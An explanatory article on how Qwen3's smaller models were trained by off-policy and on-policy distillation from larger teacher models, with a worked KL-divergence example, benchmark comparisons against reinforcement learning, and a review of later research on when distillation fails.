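In July 2025, three months after the launch, the team released updated Qwen3 models, including both mixture-of-experts sizes, in separate Instruct and Thinking versions. Developers could not turn thinking off in the new Thinking models. FriendliAI, a hosting company, says on its model page, *Qwen3 4B Thinking 2507 FP8*, that the 4-billion-parameter Thinking model supports only thinking mode and reasons for longer than before.

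Junyang Lin, one of Qwen3's core contributors, explained the split in a March 2026 essay, *From 'Reasoning' Thinking to 'Agentic' Thinking*. Many in the team had wanted a single model with adjustable effort that would eventually decide how long to think. Lin wrote that the hard part was the data. A good chat model gives short, direct answers in the requested format, while a good reasoning model uses more tokens and explores alternatives. Training on both kinds of example without careful selection gives mediocre results in both modes, and Lin admitted that the team "did not get everything right". Many business customers also wanted cheap, predictable answers for large batches of routine work and gained little from a combined model.

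Lin had direct knowledge of the work, but the account includes no measurements, and tests of the separate models only partly fit it. Wang and colleagues (2026) found that Qwen3-4B-Instruct, the separate non-thinking model, solved 63.3 per cent of AIME'24, compared with 23.3 per cent for the combined model in non-thinking mode. But it used an average of 9,932 tokens per problem, and its answers contained more reflection words than the combined model's. On MMLU-STEM, it averaged only 296 tokens. The separate non-thinking model therefore still reasoned at length on hard mathematics, which probably explains much of its higher score.

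The team put both modes back into one model with Qwen3.5 in 2026. It thinks by default, and developers can turn thinking off with the same `enable_thinking` setting. In its model card for Qwen3.5-4B, Qwen states that the model does not officially support the flags users typed to switch modes in Qwen3. An application can still switch modes between messages by changing the setting with each request.

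## Training the smaller models from the larger ones

The other six models learned from two teachers, Qwen3-32B and Qwen3-235B-A22B, in two phases. In the off-policy phase, each student learned to imitate responses that the teachers had generated. In the on-policy phase, the student generated its own responses, and training moved its next-token probabilities towards a teacher's.

### Learning from the teachers' text

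In the off-policy phase, the Qwen team had the teacher models write responses under both `/think` and `/no_think`, then trained the students to reproduce them. This taught the students both basic reasoning and the mode switch, so they needed no separate fusion stage. The *Qwen3 Technical Report* does not state how many responses there were or whether the team removed wrong ones.

A weakness of this phase is that the student learns to predict each token from text the teacher wrote, but after training it has to continue its own text. If it drops a minus sign halfway through a solution, it has seen few examples of how to recover, because the teacher rarely makes that mistake. Further errors then become more likely, and a long chain of reasoning has many steps where they can occur.

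### Correcting the student's own text

The on-policy phase deals with this by training the student on what it actually writes:

1. The student receives a prompt and writes a response in thinking or non-thinking mode.
2. The teacher, either Qwen3-32B or the flagship, processes that response and computes its own next-token probabilities at every position, given everything the student has written so far.
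3. Training adjusts the student's parameters to bring its probabilities closer to the teacher's at each position.

After the dropped minus sign, the teacher might give a high probability to "Wait", and training would make the student more likely to write it too. The teacher generates no text, so it can process the whole response in one pass, which takes much less compute than writing a solution. The teacher's and student's probabilities are simple to compare because all Qwen3 models share one vocabulary.

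*On-Policy Distillation*, published by the American AI company Thinking Machines Lab in October 2025, gives an example of which tokens the teacher penalises. The question was about ice cubes in a frying pan, and the right answer was zero because they melt. A 4-billion-parameter Qwen3 student treated it as pure arithmetic. The teacher, a later version of the flagship, gave the heaviest penalties to the tokens that began the misleading phrases. It did not penalise the wrong final answer, which was predictable from the preceding reasoning.

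Reinforcement learning would have given the whole response one low score, without showing where it went wrong. Thinking Machines Lab points out that such a score provides roughly the same amount of information however long the response is, while the information from a teacher grows with the number of tokens. But the teacher's signal measures only how closely the student agrees with it. The published description of this phase includes no program that checks whether the student's answer is correct.

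Agarwal and colleagues introduced the method in 2023 as generalized knowledge distillation, in *On-Policy Distillation of Language Models*. In one of their experiments, the teacher and student were copies of the same small model, but only the teacher had been trained on a set of school mathematics problems. Before distillation, the teacher solved 20.5 per cent of the test problems and the student 14.4 per cent. After distillation, the student surpassed the teacher, and training the student on text it had generated itself worked better than training it on fixed examples.

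### Measuring the difference between two models

The Qwen team trained the students to minimise the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, a standard measure of how far one set of probabilities is from another. For probabilities P and Q over the same tokens, it is:

KL(P‖Q) = sum over all tokens of P(token) × ln(P(token) / Q(token))

The result is zero if the two sets are identical and positive otherwise. Suppose there are three possible tokens, to which the student gives probabilities of 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2 and the teacher 0.7, 0.2 and 0.1. With the student as P, which researchers call reverse KL, the divergence is:

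0.5 × ln(0.5/0.7) + 0.3 × ln(0.3/0.2) + 0.2 × ln(0.2/0.1) ≈ 0.092

With the teacher as P, called forward KL, it is:

0.7 × ln(0.7/0.5) + 0.2 × ln(0.2/0.3) + 0.1 × ln(0.1/0.2) ≈ 0.085

Both are in nats, the unit that goes with natural logarithms. Here the direction hardly matters, but it matters more when a small student cannot match its teacher exactly. Suppose the teacher gives 0.49 to each of two good tokens and 0.02 to a bad one, and compare two imperfect students:

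| Student's probabilities (good, good, bad) | Reverse KL | Forward KL |
|---|---|---|
| 0.96, 0.02, 0.02 | 0.58 | 1.24 |
| 0.33, 0.33, 0.33 | 0.68 | 0.32 |

Reverse KL is lower for the student that sticks to one good token and almost never writes the bad one, while forward KL is lower for the student that keeps both good tokens, even though it writes the bad one a third of the time. Training with reverse KL therefore tends to make a student's output more precise but less varied. *Entropy-Aware On-Policy Distillation of Language Models* reports this loss of variety and adds forward KL wherever the teacher's predictions are uncertain. On six mathematics benchmarks, the change raised pass@8 by 1.4 points for Qwen3-0.6B-Base and by 5.1 points for Qwen3-4B-Base.

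The Qwen team did not say which direction of KL divergence it used. Reverse KL is more likely, since it is standard in later work on the method.

### Distillation against reinforcement learning

To justify skipping reinforcement learning for the small models, the team compared it with distillation on Qwen3-8B. Both runs started from the same checkpoint, taken after the off-policy phase, and used only math and programming questions.

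| Training | AIME'24 | AIME'25 | LiveCodeBench v5 | GPQA-Diamond | GPU hours |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Off-policy distillation only | 55.0 | 42.8 | 42.0 | 55.6 | not given |
| Then reinforcement learning | 67.6 | 55.5 | 52.9 | 61.3 | 17,920 |
| Then on-policy distillation | 74.4 | 65.5 | 60.3 | 63.3 | 1,800 |

Distillation scored higher than reinforcement learning on every benchmark and used a tenth of the compute. Its 10-point lead on AIME'25 amounts to three of the 30 problems, a gap that chance would not easily produce with 64 attempts at each problem. The team published only one run of each method, on one model size, and did not show whether reinforcement learning was still improving the model when training stopped.

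The distilled checkpoint's scores were also close to those of the released Qwen3-8B, which scored 76.0 on AIME'24 and 67.3 on AIME'25. On LiveCodeBench, the released model scored 2.8 points lower than the checkpoint.

In thinking mode, the distilled Qwen3-4B scored 73.8 on AIME'24, slightly above the 72.6 scored by DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-32B, a model eight times larger that DeepSeek had trained on R1's responses. Qwen3-4B also started from a newer base model, so its result isn't due to distillation alone. Below 4 billion parameters, scores drop quickly, to 48.3 for Qwen3-1.7B and 10.7 for Qwen3-0.6B.

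### What the one-tenth figure leaves out

The Qwen3 Technical Report states that distillation needs a tenth of the GPU hours of the full four-stage training in its overview of post-training, and a tenth of those of reinforcement learning in its discussion of the experiment. The figures support only the comparison with reinforcement learning, because the team did not publish the GPU hours for four-stage training of any model, or for the off-policy phase, which the small models also need.

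The Qwen3 Technical Report also does not specify whether the 1,800 GPU hours include running the teacher. This could make a real difference, because when Thinking Machines Lab estimated the computation for an 8B student with a 32B teacher, the teacher accounted for about half. Its share of GPU hours would be smaller because it can process many tokens in parallel.

The saving from distillation excludes the cost of training the teacher. That is reasonable for Alibaba's own decision, since it wanted to release the two large models anyway and could spread their cost over six students. It is also reasonable for a lab that can download a suitable teacher. A lab without one loses the saving because it has to train the teacher first. The same limit applied to Alibaba's largest models, which had no stronger Qwen3 model to learn from.

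### Did the student learn to solve new problems?

The Qwen team also claimed that distillation expands the range of solutions a student model can find. It based this on pass@64, the share of problems solved at least once in 64 attempts, which distillation raised from 90.0 to 93.3 on AIME'24 and from 83.3 to 86.7 on AIME'25. Reinforcement learning left both scores unchanged.

Each rise is one more problem solved out of 30. If a model solves a problem once in 64 attempts on average, it will solve that problem at least once in only about two out of three sets of 64 attempts, so one more success in each year could easily be luck. Still, the result is consistent with the idea that a student model can learn solutions from a teacher that it would rarely find alone.

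*Towards Understanding On-Policy Distillation through the Lens of Test-Time Scaling* (Ge, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tested the idea with eight student–teacher pairs and up to 1,024 attempts per problem. Single-attempt accuracy rose in all eight pairs. At the largest number of attempts, the share of problems solved rose in both programming pairs and both factual-question pairs, but fell in three of the four mathematics pairs. In the worst case, a student based on Qwen3-1.7B-Base gained 7.8 points on AIME'24 with a single attempt but lost 16.7 points, or five of the 30 problems, with 1,024 attempts.

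Both changes can happen at once because the two measures depend on different problems. Suppose training raises a student's success rate on one problem from 50 to 70 per cent and lowers it on another from 1 to 0.1 per cent. Average accuracy rises from 25.5 to about 35 per cent, but the chance of solving the second problem at least once in 1,024 attempts falls from almost 100 to 64 per cent. Ge and colleagues proved that this can happen even when the teacher is better than the student on every problem.

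Their results make it unsafe to assume that distillation generally widens the range of problems a model can solve, but they don't contradict the Qwen team's figures, which stop at 64 attempts and come from a larger student model.

### Repeating the result outside Alibaba

To reproduce the Qwen team's result, Thinking Machines Lab first trained Qwen3-8B-Base on 400,000 prompts with responses by QwQ-32B, and the model scored 60 per cent on AIME'24. About 150 steps of on-policy distillation then raised its score to 70 per cent. The lab estimated that reaching 70 per cent by training on such responses alone would have taken about 2 million prompts, and that distillation used 9 to 30 times less compute, depending on whether the compute for generating the responses is counted.

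This confirms that the method works with public tools, but it is weaker support for the comparison with reinforcement learning. The lab took its reinforcement learning score from the Qwen team's table. It also used the released Qwen3-8B as the teacher, because that model worked slightly better than Qwen3-32B. The student was therefore relearning part of what Alibaba had already taught a model of the same size.

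In a separate experiment, the lab trained Qwen3-8B-Base with reinforcement learning for 70 steps, then distilled the resulting model into a fresh copy of the base model. The copy matched its teacher in fewer than 10 steps, with an estimated 50 to 100 times less computation. But that teacher existed only because of the earlier reinforcement learning. The lab interprets the result to mean that most of the computation in reinforcement learning goes into searching for a good strategy, and that distillation is a quick way to pass on one that already exists.

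Thinking Machines Lab also fine-tuned Qwen3-32B on only its own responses, and the model's instruction-following score fell at every practical learning rate. The lab suggests that each batch differs slightly from the model's usual output by chance, so every update shifts the model a little, and the fixed responses gradually stop matching what it would write. This may help explain why the large models lost a little mathematical ability in Stage 3, when the Qwen team fine-tuned them partly on their own solutions. On-policy distillation avoids this drift because the student keeps generating new text and the teacher stays the same.

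### When a stronger teacher doesn't help

By 2026, researchers had found many cases in which the method failed. In *Rethinking On-Policy Distillation of Large Language Models*, Li, Zuo and colleagues (2026) trained a 1.5B reasoning model with two teachers. The student closed more than 80 per cent of the gap to the first teacher, which was the same model after further reinforcement learning. It did not improve with the second, a 7B model from the same family with slightly higher scores.

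Li and colleagues concluded that the teacher must have abilities the student hasn't already learned, and that the two must reason in similar ways. The 7B model had been trained on the same data with the same recipe, so it had little to add. They then used the 7B model to teach the 1.5B model that had been trained with reinforcement learning. The student lost all its gains from that training, even though the 7B model scored slightly higher. On-policy distillation trains the student to reason like the teacher, whether or not this is an improvement.

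The same pattern appeared with Qwen3 models in non-thinking mode. Qwen3-4B was of limited use as a teacher for Qwen3-1.7B, but a version with extra reinforcement learning in mathematics helped much more. Alibaba's own setup was more favourable because its teachers, unlike its students, had been through reinforcement learning.

Experiments by Li and colleagues also support putting the off-policy phase first. A Qwen3-1.7B-Base student trained on 200,000 of its teacher's responses before on-policy distillation improved more smoothly and ended with better performance than one that skipped this step. Part of the advantage may come from the extra training. *OfficeTown* (2026), a project on AI agents for office work, used the same order to train Qwen3.5-9B, with 1,982 demonstrations followed by on-policy distillation on 828 tasks.

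Long responses are a more serious problem for reasoning models. With the successful 1.5B pair, Li and colleagues got the best results from responses of up to 3,000 or 7,000 tokens. Training became unstable at 10,000 and 15,000, probably because the teacher loses its advantage as the student's text gets longer. When the teacher took over after 1,000 tokens, its accuracy was 37 points higher than the student's, but after 16,000 tokens it was 2 points higher. *A Formula-Driven Survey and Research Agenda for On-Policy Distillation* (2026) describes the same risk, that students may write text for which a teacher's corrections are unreliable. Qwen3-8B often needs more than 10,000 tokens for an AIME problem, so either the Qwen team found a way to avoid this problem or it was less severe with larger models. The team did not publish the response lengths it used.

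Researchers disagree about what makes a teacher fail. *Demystifying On-Policy Distillation* (2026) reports that the most capable teacher it tested failed, and that success depended on whether the teacher's token scores separated a student's correct answers from its wrong ones. Li and colleagues found that their successful and unsuccessful teachers separated correct and wrong answers about equally well. They suspect that the unsuccessful teacher's corrections at different positions partly cancel out, but have not tested this. *Why On-Policy Distillation Sometimes Fails* (2026) reports that, across several models and tasks, training often stalls while the student is still far from matching its teacher.

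### What later Qwen models kept

Alibaba reused the two distillation phases, with the same two teachers, for Qwen3-Omni, a model for text, images, audio and video. It also used the two phases for the smaller vision models in the *Qwen3-VL Technical Report* (2025). The team distilled those models with text alone, and their reasoning about images improved as well. Both Qwen3-Omni and the smaller vision models went through reinforcement learning after distillation, so the team no longer treated distillation as a complete substitute for it in smaller models.

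The *Qwen3.5-Omni Technical Report* (2026) describes using different teachers. The team trained separate specialists in areas such as coding, vision and audio, all from the same base model, then combined their abilities in one student by training it on their responses. In the next stage, called on-policy distillation, the model answered a written question, and that answer became the training target for the spoken version of the same question. As described, this is closer to SFT on the model's own best answers than to token-by-token correction by a teacher.

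*Qwen3.8-Omni* (2026) keeps the specialists and the final reinforcement learning but describes no on-policy distillation. Developers outside Alibaba have also adopted on-policy distillation. Li and colleagues list GLM-5 and MiMo among the models trained with it, and Ge and colleagues add DeepSeek-V4.
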